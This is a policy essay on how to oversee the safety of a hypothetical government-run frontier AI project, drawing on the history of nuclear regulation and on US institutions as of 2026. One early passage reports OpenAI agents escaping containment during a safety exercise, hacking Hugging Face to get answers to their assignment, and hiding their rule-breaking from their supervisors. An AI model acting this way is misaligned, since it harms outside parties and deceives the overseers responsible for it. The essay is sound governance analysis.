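# Independent safety oversight for a government-run frontier AI project

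## Government-run AI projects and the problem of self-regulation

In a government-run frontier AI project, a state directs the building of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. State officials would set the goals, provide much of the money, control who enters the buildings and decide how to use the resulting systems. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a full project of this kind. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading systems, and most of the debate in Washington has been about how far to regulate them.

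When a government regulates a company's AI system, officials can inspect it, license it or forbid it, and the company can challenge their decisions in court. If the government runs the project itself, its officials are responsible for both building the system and regulating it. This applies even if a company employs the engineers, as long as the government directs their work. Contractors also did much of the hands-on work in the US nuclear weapons program.

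In the hypothetical program discussed here ("the project"), the state builds the AI itself. Two bills would give the state other roles. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, would make it an examiner by having the Secretary of Energy establish a program to evaluate advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would share in the wealth AI companies create, which would make the state an investor while the companies go on building (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

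### What the project would build

A developer makes a frontier model in a training run, during which thousands of specialized chips adjust an enormous list of numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. These numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them has the model, which is why advocates of a government project often discuss espionage.

Internal deployment means using an unreleased model inside the organization that built it. A developer might have a new model write code for its successor while the public is still using an older one. In a secret project, almost all use would be internal, so a rule requiring approval before public release might never apply.

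An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them.

A limited case of this occurred in July 2026. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents admitted to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later put the number that joined the attack lower, at about 700 of some 1,200 agents. Hugging Face raised the first public alarm when it disclosed the break-in on July 16. On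 July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the technical report it published in August.

### The main proposals

The best-known account is "The Project", a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which is both a forecast and a recommendation. He expected the US government to be running some kind of project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He argued that no startup could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that a technology of such military importance belongs under a public chain of command. He expected AI companies and cloud providers to work for the government much as defense contractors do, rather than be nationalized outright, with the core researchers moved into a secure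 facility. He also thought safety would come partly from winning, because a project with a secure lead could slow down at dangerous moments.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, published its annual report in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners called for multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch, money for AI and data center companies, and top priority in defense procurement. Their recommendation did not include a safety overseer.

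Proposals for an international project start from a different worry, that one country might end up with all the power. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, use Intelsat as a precedent. This consortium built the first global network of communications satellites. Members' votes were weighted by investment, and the United States began with a majority. A similar AI project would still be government-run, but other member states would have a reason to question the leading partner's judgment, and perhaps the standing to do so. How well they could do this would depend on how much the leading partner let them see.

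Advocates of a government-run AI project have written far more about computing power and security than about who would judge whether the project's AI system is safe, though the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed a safety board to do this.

Others think nobody should start such a project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American rush to build superintelligence would invite sabotage or escalation from China. Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), judged that centralizing development would probably do more harm than good, mostly by concentrating power. If they are right, even good oversight is a poor substitute for not starting the project, and could make the project seem more acceptable than it is.

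### Where things stand in December 2026

The closest thing the United States has to a government AI project is the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy, though the resemblance is limited. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that opens by describing a race for global technology dominance in AI. The project is closer to a very large scientific instrument than to the Manhattan Project, to which commentators compared it. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the department will combine its supercomputers and data into a "closed-loop" platform for experiments, which roughly means that AI systems help design experiments and then learn from the results. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists experimental facilities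 and AI systems among the components. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The Genesis Mission has funding commitments, but Congress has not settled its budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Industry partners have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens (the units of text companies use to meter model use) and other contributions. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. In their November draft, Senate appropriators offered at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is running on last year's funding levels under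 a stopgap that expires on December 11.

None of this amounts to an AGI project. The stated goal is scientific discovery, and the industry pledges suggest that the government depends on companies for at least some of the models it uses. Model development may become a larger part of the mission, since the Department of Energy launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026. But a platform for using AI in science does not have to become a program for racing to AGI, and so far nobody in charge of Genesis has presented it as one.

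The Super Intelligence Force, which takes its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI, does not build AI itself. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead while protecting the interests of Americans. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and the investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside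 participants. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who is also a member.

Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, or until about February 1, 2027, if counted from the announcement. Its members are to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend stronger responses under existing law. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain primarily responsible for managing risk. The Force "will not function as an AI research laboratory", according to the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its work may continue after the deadline or move to a permanent agency.

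Clayton has openly promised to promote both AI and safety. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials can hold both aims in good faith, but when a safety finding would mean losing the lead, the same people must decide which aim gives way.

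In November the Justice Department created its own task force, which serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It targets foreign states, criminal organizations and others who misuse AI, according to *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* in the National Law Review. Its founding memorandum assigns it six functions, none of which concerns the safety of AI that the government itself might build.

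Two bills in Congress would go in the other direction. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the secretary's department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that surpasses people across most fields or could disempower humanity.

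After the pause, companies would need the department's authorization to develop covered models and its approval to deploy them. Officials could inspect the models and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would not build AI itself. A separate House bill from June, which AIP lists as the *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also create a new department, but it has no cosponsors.

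The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won 56 Senate seats and a large House majority in the November election, but 56 votes are too few to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found the shape of any AI effort still unclear, with some incoming committee leaders lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors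 would have to reintroduce them.

### When the builder is also the judge

Self-regulation means that the organization running a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. People usually accuse companies of it, but a government project would be a more complete case, because when a state builds, owns, classifies and regulates the same system, no outside party is able to contradict it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a version of this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the 1970s.

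Today, other companies and an AI developer's own employees can publicly contradict it. Hugging Face did so in July by reporting that somebody had attacked it. The Los Angeles Times quoted signed statements supporting the Sanders-Casar bill from a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a Google DeepMind engineer. On a government-run project, staff with security clearances would have to submit such statements for review if they touched on classified work, and would risk prosecution for revealing the evidence behind them. A victim outside the project might never learn who had attacked it.

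Congress can act as a check on a government-run project because it has its own powers and its own voters. Both chambers turned down the budget request for the Genesis Mission, and Darío Gil, the official in charge, has spent months giving committees briefings and demonstrations to win them over. He has also had to answer press reports that his office diverts research money to Genesis, as Zhang noted. But much of Genesis's work is public. In a classified project, a few members of Congress might be briefed by the project's own managers and have no other account to compare. Congress would still have the formal power to object, but it would lack much of the knowledge needed to use it.

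An independent overseer is a body that judges the project's safety without answering to its managers. Asking for one is not enough, because "independent" can mean at least four things, and a body can be independent in one sense but not the others.

Separate management means the overseer's chief does not take orders from the people who must deliver the system. Having its own information means its staff can test the model, read the logs and question the engineers without relying on a briefing. Legal power of its own means the project must obey it on some matters. The strongest form is stop authority, the power to forbid or halt an activity such as a training run. Protection from reprisal means officials who dislike a finding cannot respond by dismissing the overseer's members or cutting its funding. An overseer can have one of these without the others. For example, a safety team inside the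 project might have excellent information but lack the other three, and a panel of university professors might be almost impossible to punish but not know what the project is doing.

Later sections test institutions, chiefly from the US nuclear program, on these four points. The bodies now under discussion in Washington would meet them unevenly if a president ordered a project tomorrow. The Super Intelligence Force answers to the White House and has a mandate to review and recommend, so it would lack at least separate management and the authority to stop the project. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would have strong legal powers over companies and its own means of inspecting their models. But its secretary would be a cabinet member, whom the president who ordered the project could dismiss at will. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would add an expert board to give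 independent scientific advice, but the summary gives that board no power to halt anything. The act's prohibitions apply to any "person or entity" and do not mention a project run by the government itself, so the department's authority over one is uncertain.

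## Separating the regulator from the builder

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program from the Army. Five civilian commissioners ran the weapons plants and also decided how safe the plants had to be. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history prepared for the board of that name, traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders had also set and enforced their own safety rules. The commissioners could ignore their expert advisers. In 1948 a safety panel warned that continuing the AEC's waste disposal methods for decades would present "the gravest of problems". By the end of the Cold War, the weapons sites were storing millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in tanks.

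In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC to help them build a nuclear power industry. It did so partly for fear of losing a race. A year earlier, Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win. Under the new law, the AEC had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the AEC's regulatory successor, concludes that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency.

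The AEC's commissioners cared about safety, partly because an accident could have destroyed the industry, but they also worried about regulating too much. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was nuclear power being "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 the AEC approved construction of an experimental type of reactor in Michigan despite the reservations of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent.

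### The core cooling hearings

The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency core cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to flood the core with water before that happens. Engineers had once relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could breach the building, so public safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling.

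Nobody had tested these emergency cooling systems at near full size. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it kept diverting money from this and other safety research to the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core.

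The tests cast doubt on the computer programs that engineers used to predict how cooling systems would behave, though they imitated a real reactor too poorly to prove that real systems would fail. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from its own oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971 it issued "interim acceptance criteria", the rules for a plant's emergency cooling, before a task force had finished studying the problem.

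Some of the AEC's own experts had already objected. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a 1970s chapter that Princeton has put online, tells their story from the outside critics' side. Morris Rosen, who led the AEC branch that analyzed reactor systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar told the task force that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors. In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the criteria allowed. The AEC cancelled funding for the experiments the same month it issued the criteria.

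The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, raised the issue in licensing hearings for individual plants. To avoid having the same argument at every plant, the AEC held 135 days of national hearings over a year and a half, starting in January 1972. The AEC appointed the hearing board and reserved the final decision for its own commissioners. It refused to let the critics subpoena documents or witnesses, but it released many internal memos after the critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

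Under questioning, AEC witnesses contradicted the official position. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that if one variable changed by 20 percent, a cooling system that met the criteria could fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said a change of that size was within measurement uncertainty. Stephen Hanauer, the task force's chairman, disagreed with Lauben but admitted that Lauben understood that area better. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues at AEC laboratories and headquarters who shared his concerns.

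Milton Shaw ran both reactor development and reactor safety research at the AEC, so he controlled both the breeder program and the funding for research on whether ordinary reactors were safe. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his team remove discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw admitted that he had censored the reports in a sense, but argued that they should stick to facts and not speculate. Haire later lost his post, though the people responsible denied it was a reprisal. Rosen had already been moved to an advisory job as the hearings began.

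Other managers wanted the experts to speak. James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman in August 1971, asked Oak Ridge's director to have his staff testify without reservation. The trade paper *Nucleonics Week* reported that Schlesinger was upset to learn how doubtful the criteria's scientific basis was, because his staff had assured him it was sound. The AEC's two jobs had made it harder even for its chairman to get accurate information.

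In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its local licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. It issued the final criteria in December 1973. They were somewhat stricter than the interim ones, and the regulatory staff thought some reactors might have to run up to 20 percent below full power until their owners improved the cooling. The critics considered the changes largely cosmetic.

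The critics showed that AEC managers had claimed more certainty about the cooling systems than their own specialists had, but never proved that the systems would fail. They relied on public licensing hearings, unclassified technical reports, a disclosure law and a steady supply of leaked documents. Critics of a secret AI project would lack most of these.

### What Congress separated in 1974

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over licensing and regulating civilian nuclear power. The development agency took over the weapons complex, the national laboratories and reactor development, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

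Some supporters of the split wanted stricter regulation, but others wanted more reactors. During the energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon had asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably to speed up licensing.

The NRC's main power is licensing. A company must submit a safety analysis and get the NRC's permission before building a reactor. Under the two-step process inherited from the AEC, it also needed a second approval before loading fuel. An adviser can't withhold permission, so work continues unless the adviser persuades someone else to stop it.

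The NRC can also impose penalties. Under the 1974 Act, as summarized in Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and face a civil penalty if they knowingly fail to. But fines can be small. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC proposed to fine the plant's operator $155,000, the legal maximum according to Time's *Energy*. The NRC's control over the site's undamaged second reactor, which it kept shut until 1985, mattered far more.

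Licensing would matter even more in a government project. If one federal agency fines another, taxpayers' money moves between public accounts and no owner loses anything. Refusing to license a training run would delay the project, and its managers would care most about delays.

### What Three Mile Island revealed about the NRC

At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Regulators had spent years on the danger of a large pipe break and much less time on small mechanical failures that operators could make worse.

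The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that separation had not changed the NRC's outlook. An NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The inquiry concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given priority to overall safety. If a problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license an individual plant without resolving it. The plant's operators had been trained to NRC standards, but the inquiry considered those standards too shallow to prepare them for the accident.

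The NRC's special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also harshly criticized the agency's management. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. The NRC had inherited much of its staff and many of its habits from the AEC, and its workload still consisted largely of applications from companies awaiting decisions. An AI regulator whose main task was to clear one model after another for use could likewise neglect problems common to all of them, because those problems might never delay the approval of any particular model.

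Even so, the split changed who made the final decision. Walker and Wellock write that the NRC's safety judgments were harder to override for the sake of development than the AEC regulatory staff's had been. After the accident, the NRC, which had no reactor program of its own to protect from the cost, put much more emphasis on human error and imposed new requirements on the industry.

### The weapons plants stayed outside

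The 1974 Act left the agency that produced nuclear weapons to regulate its own work. Congress had required licenses for commercial reactors in 1954 because it was letting private companies own dangerous materials and wanted to keep public control over them. The government already owned the weapons plants, and the assumption was that public ownership provided public control, so nobody in Congress took up the question of changing how the plants were regulated.

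Offenhauer describes how licensing then made the commercial and weapons sides diverge. The commercial side had to write standards that regulators could defend in public and hire more staff to apply them. Citizens could ask for hearings and comment on proposed rules. The weapons side had none of these pressures, and the secrecy of the arms race made it easier to put production before safety. By 1989, all the major facilities producing nuclear materials for weapons had shut down for safety reasons.

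Congress considered full regulation in the late 1980s but feared that a strong regulator could stop weapons production. Some policymakers said that delay and expense imposed in the name of safety could amount to "unilateral disarmament". Others doubted that ordinary regulation suited such specialized technical work. Congress compromised in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which could investigate and make recommendations but had no power to license or enforce.

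In December 1995, an advisory committee appointed by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary recommended that an outside body regulate nearly all nuclear safety at the Energy Department's sites, and named the NRC and a restructured Safety Board as candidates. O'Leary endorsed regulation by the NRC in 1996. The NRC and the department then began a pilot program at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge and a spent-fuel basin at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NRC staff inspected these facilities and worked out what a license would require, but the NRC did not license them.

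NRC staff concluded that outside regulation was feasible and would require few physical changes at the pilot sites. Energy Department officials thought the costs and unresolved legal questions outweighed the benefits, and in 1999, under Secretary Bill Richardson, they declined to pursue the change. The Safety Board had also argued against licensing defense facilities, saying that its existing oversight worked. Congress did not act, and the proposal ended largely because the department that would have been regulated no longer supported it.

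A regulator can license classified work and government-owned facilities. The NRC licenses the private factories that make fuel for Navy reactors, which is classified work. The 1974 Act also gave it authority over certain Energy Department facilities, including some for long-term storage of highly radioactive waste, and in 1998 Congress added a plant to turn surplus plutonium into commercial reactor fuel. None of these cases gave the NRC authority over a program at the center of an arms race, as a frontier AI project would be.

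### Who could regulate a government AI project

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the most obvious candidate for regulator on technical grounds. It tests advanced models and has worked with the companies that build them. But the department set it up in 2025 as a center for voluntary agreements, without the power to forbid a training run or compel a developer to open its systems to inspection. Its mission also includes promoting American leadership in AI standards. Congress would have to give it legal powers and a narrower mission before the center could act as the regulator.

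The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensing experience and stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. However, it has no general authority over AI and few staff who could evaluate a frontier model. The White House has also tightened its control over the agency since 2025. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but Congress did not design it to license a federal program.

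The Energy Department has supercomputers, laboratories and long experience with secret work. Senator Hawley's bill would make it the examiner of advanced AI. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, and its laboratories would be a natural place for a government frontier project. If it both built and examined the system, the arrangement would closely resemble the 1946 design, with one secretary responsible for delivering the system and for judging whether it was safe.

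A new agency could avoid that problem, though it would start without experienced staff. Sanders and Casar's bill would create such an agency. The agency's authority over a federal project is uncertain, but Congress could settle it by naming government AI projects in the law as activities that need a license, much as it named particular Energy Department facilities in 1974.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or expanding what a model is permitted to do. This board would be much stronger than an advisory panel, but Hastings-Woodhouse also counts it as part of the project's leadership, along with executive branch officials. If its members were also responsible for reaching AGI before a rival, they would be in much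 the same position as the AEC's commissioners. A law could reduce this risk by making safety the board's only job.

A president who told one body, such as the Super Intelligence Force, both to win the race and to judge the project's safety would repeat the central mistake of the 1946 Act. The president and Congress will ultimately have to weigh the danger of losing a race against the danger of an unsafe system. They can do so only if the safety finding reaches them before anyone with a stake in the schedule can soften it.

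### The cost of separation

The best argument against separation is that safety knowledge comes from building the system. People who train a model see its failures first and know which tests it has already encountered. An outside regulator may ask the wrong questions, or approve a model because it passed a test that the builders know is weak. This problem could be worse in AI than in nuclear power, because methods for testing models are immature and may change within months. Few people are able to judge a secret project's work, and the project would employ many of them.

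The AEC's history supports part of this argument. The outside critics depended on Oak Ridge's scientists, and Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who led their technical case, readily said those scientists knew more than he did. But he also told the hearing board that the trouble with the experts was "that they are not heard". Rosen and Colmar worked inside the AEC, and their knowledge still did not change the interim criteria.

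Congress tried to address the knowledge problem in 1974 by giving the NRC its own research office. An AI regulator would need something similar, with enough computing power to repeat the project's tests and run its own. It could still pay scientists at the project's laboratories for safety studies, as long as the regulator controlled the money. When the AEC disliked the findings of the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments, it could cancel them because it also funded them.

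## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or "the Board") is the closest existing example of an outside body overseeing the safety of a secret government program. Its members and staff examine the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department makes and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste.

When Congress created the Board in 1988, few lawmakers disputed that the weapons plants needed outside oversight. According to Offenhauer, the Chernobyl accident and disclosures about the condition of the aging plants had alarmed the public, and officials worried about losing support for the nuclear deterrent. Congress did not want a regulator that could hold up weapons production, so it settled on a board whose advice the Secretary of Energy could reject but had to answer.

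### Membership and powers

The Board's governing law, reprinted in *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (DNFSB, 2023), provides for five members. The president appoints them from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and they must be respected experts in nuclear safety. No more than three may belong to the same party. None may work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them. They serve five-year terms, and the statute sets no limit on the president's power to dismiss them.

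The Board's jurisdiction covers "defense nuclear facilities", which are roughly the department's nuclear plants and reactors that serve national security, plus its nuclear waste stores. Congress excluded the Navy's reactor program, the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, waste sites that the NRC licenses, and the safety of the weapons themselves. The Board can therefore question how workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas take a warhead apart, but not how the laboratories designed it. Its members are still entitled to any information about weapons that they need for their work.

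The Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or who does not need it for their duties. The companies that run the plants must give the Board the same access, but only to the extent that their contracts require it or they consent.

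The Board can also demand reports from the Secretary, who must provide them even if they contain classified information. It can hold hearings, question witnesses under oath, and subpoena people and documents. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Board can ask a federal court to enforce it. It can station its own staff at the sites.

The Board has strong powers to investigate but much less power over what is done with its findings. In the statute, Congress described the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants, so the official in charge of production also has the last word on most safety questions. The Board must review the design of each new facility before construction begins, but Congress specified that nothing the Board does, or fails to do, under this duty may delay or prevent construction.

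### From draft to implementation

The Board's main tool is the formal recommendation. The statute sets out what each side must do and how long it has.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Board sends the Secretary a draft with its findings and data | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The Secretary may comment on the draft | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| The Board sends the final recommendation, publishes it and invites public comments | 30 days for comments |
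| The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes the reply | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board reaffirms or revises its recommendation | No deadline |
| The Secretary makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports to six congressional committees | 30 days from the Board's notice |
| The Secretary sends the Board a plan for the parts accepted | 90 days from publication of the final decision, plus 45 if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress |
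| The Secretary carries out the plan | One year, after which the Secretary must tell Congress why the work is late and when it will end |

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation at once and both sides use all the time allowed, the process takes about 17 months from the first draft to the finished work, or 20 with the extensions. The Secretary can also tell the president and Congress that carrying out an accepted recommendation is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would interfere with stockpile requirements.

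A faster process applies when there is an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety. The Board sends its recommendation to the president and the Secretary at the same time, the Secretary gives the president an opinion, and the president decides. The statute sets no deadline for that decision and does not halt the work in the meantime.

The Secretary of Energy can always refuse a Board recommendation, but must put the reasons in writing, publish them and send them to Congress. The duty to publish does not apply if the material is classified.

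### What the Board's advice achieved

Offenhauer found that Secretaries of Energy accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first two decades and drew up a plan for each. Early recommendations dealt with restarting reactors at the Savannah River Site, resuming plutonium work at Rocky Flats in Colorado and handling nuclear waste at Hanford in Washington State. Offenhauer attributes the acceptance record to the Secretary's duty to reply and the standing of the Board's first members, who had decades of experience in engineering and management. However, the Board commissioned Offenhauer's history, and a Secretary can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

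This happened with Recommendation 2020-1. The Board had found that the department's nuclear safety rules were too weak to ensure adequate protection at every site. The department accepted at least part of the recommendation, since it wrote an implementation plan. The most important item in the plan was a new order on the "safety basis", the set of documents that governs how each facility may operate safely. Experts from the department, industry and the Board drafted the order together.

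The department had promised to issue the order by December 27, 2024, along with a standard for reviewing safety documents. It was to revise another standard, for sorting facilities by hazard, by June 8, 2025. On May 8, 2025, it told the Board that it could not estimate when it would finish any of the three until it better understood the changes under way in the department. Lee (2026), the Board's remaining member, reported to Congress in January that the department could have proposed a new schedule but did not. The order was 16 months late by April 29, 2026, when the DNFSB (2026) wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright to complain.

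A recommendation to firm up the department's safety rules had led to a jointly written order that was never issued. Meanwhile, the department had started rewriting its safety rules on a large scale and had stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the Board commented on drafts.

A rejected recommendation can still have some effect. The department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, about the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. In October 2023 the Board instead used its power to demand reports, and required a yearly account of the department's progress in upgrading safety systems to protect nearby workers from a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake. This kept the issue under review until the department missed the report due on April 4, 2026.

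The Board has also got results with ordinary letters. In June 2025 it questioned whether controls at Hanford would reliably prevent an explosion of radioactive liquid waste after an earthquake. The department gave a briefing in September, 12 days late, and delivered the written report by the end of the following April.

The Board had less success in a dispute over an underground laboratory in Nevada. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program, was considering exempting the laboratory from requirements on fire suppression and on protecting people underground. NNSA's own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff spent five months trying to arrange a review, but NNSA leaders conditionally approved the exemption before the staff could carry it out.

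A regulator with stop authority could have delayed the exemption until the review was finished. The Board had to rely on the department's leaders agreeing with it, or at least fearing the embarrassment of a public refusal. That worked for a long time and probably spared both sides some legal fights, but it left the Board with little recourse when the department stopped answering.

### Order 140.1 and Congress's response

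The first major dispute over access began in May 2018, when the department issued Order 140.1. The order sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The deputy secretary of energy told a public hearing that the department meant to preserve the Board's access to the sites, but the Board, which then had four members, was not convinced.

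Under the order, department officials also claimed the right to decide what fell within the Board's jurisdiction and to withhold "deliberative" information, meaning drafts and internal advice that precede a decision. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, enacted in December 2019. According to the DNFSB, the act narrowed the Secretary's authority to refuse access. The Secretary must now notify the Board in writing of any denial, and both must report denials to Congress twice a year. The act also bars the Board from publishing deliberative information it receives from the department, which implies that the Board is entitled to receive it.

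The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the department had wrongly tried to claim the power to decide what the Board could see. The department replaced the order with a revised one that acknowledged the Board's right to deliberative information. In February 2022, the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on how they would work together. The arrangement seemed to hold for a while. On July 1, 2025, the Board's acting chairman at the time told Congress that there had been no denials in the previous six months (Summers, 2025).

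### The denials of 2026

Unfulfilled requests began to accumulate in October 2025. In January Lee still had no formal denials to report to Congress, because the Secretary had not issued any. Officials had instead left requests unanswered or answered them late.

By the end of April the DNFSB had a list of 12 requests that the department had refused, cut back or not met. One was for the draft action plan of a team set up to improve production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The team's remit included reducing safety basis requirements. Another was for a completed internal study of the pit mission. The Board had also asked for a memorandum on eliminating the long-standing principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable".

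Managers at the Nevada National Security Site stopped sending the Board's staff regular safety and operations reports in January, cut off their access to site databases in February and excluded them from safety meetings in March. The managers did not tell the Board beforehand. When the staff asked again, the managers supplied some reports and a schedule of safety work, but blacked out whatever they thought did not concern defense nuclear facilities. The Board objected that the blacked-out parts might contain information relevant to nuclear safety.

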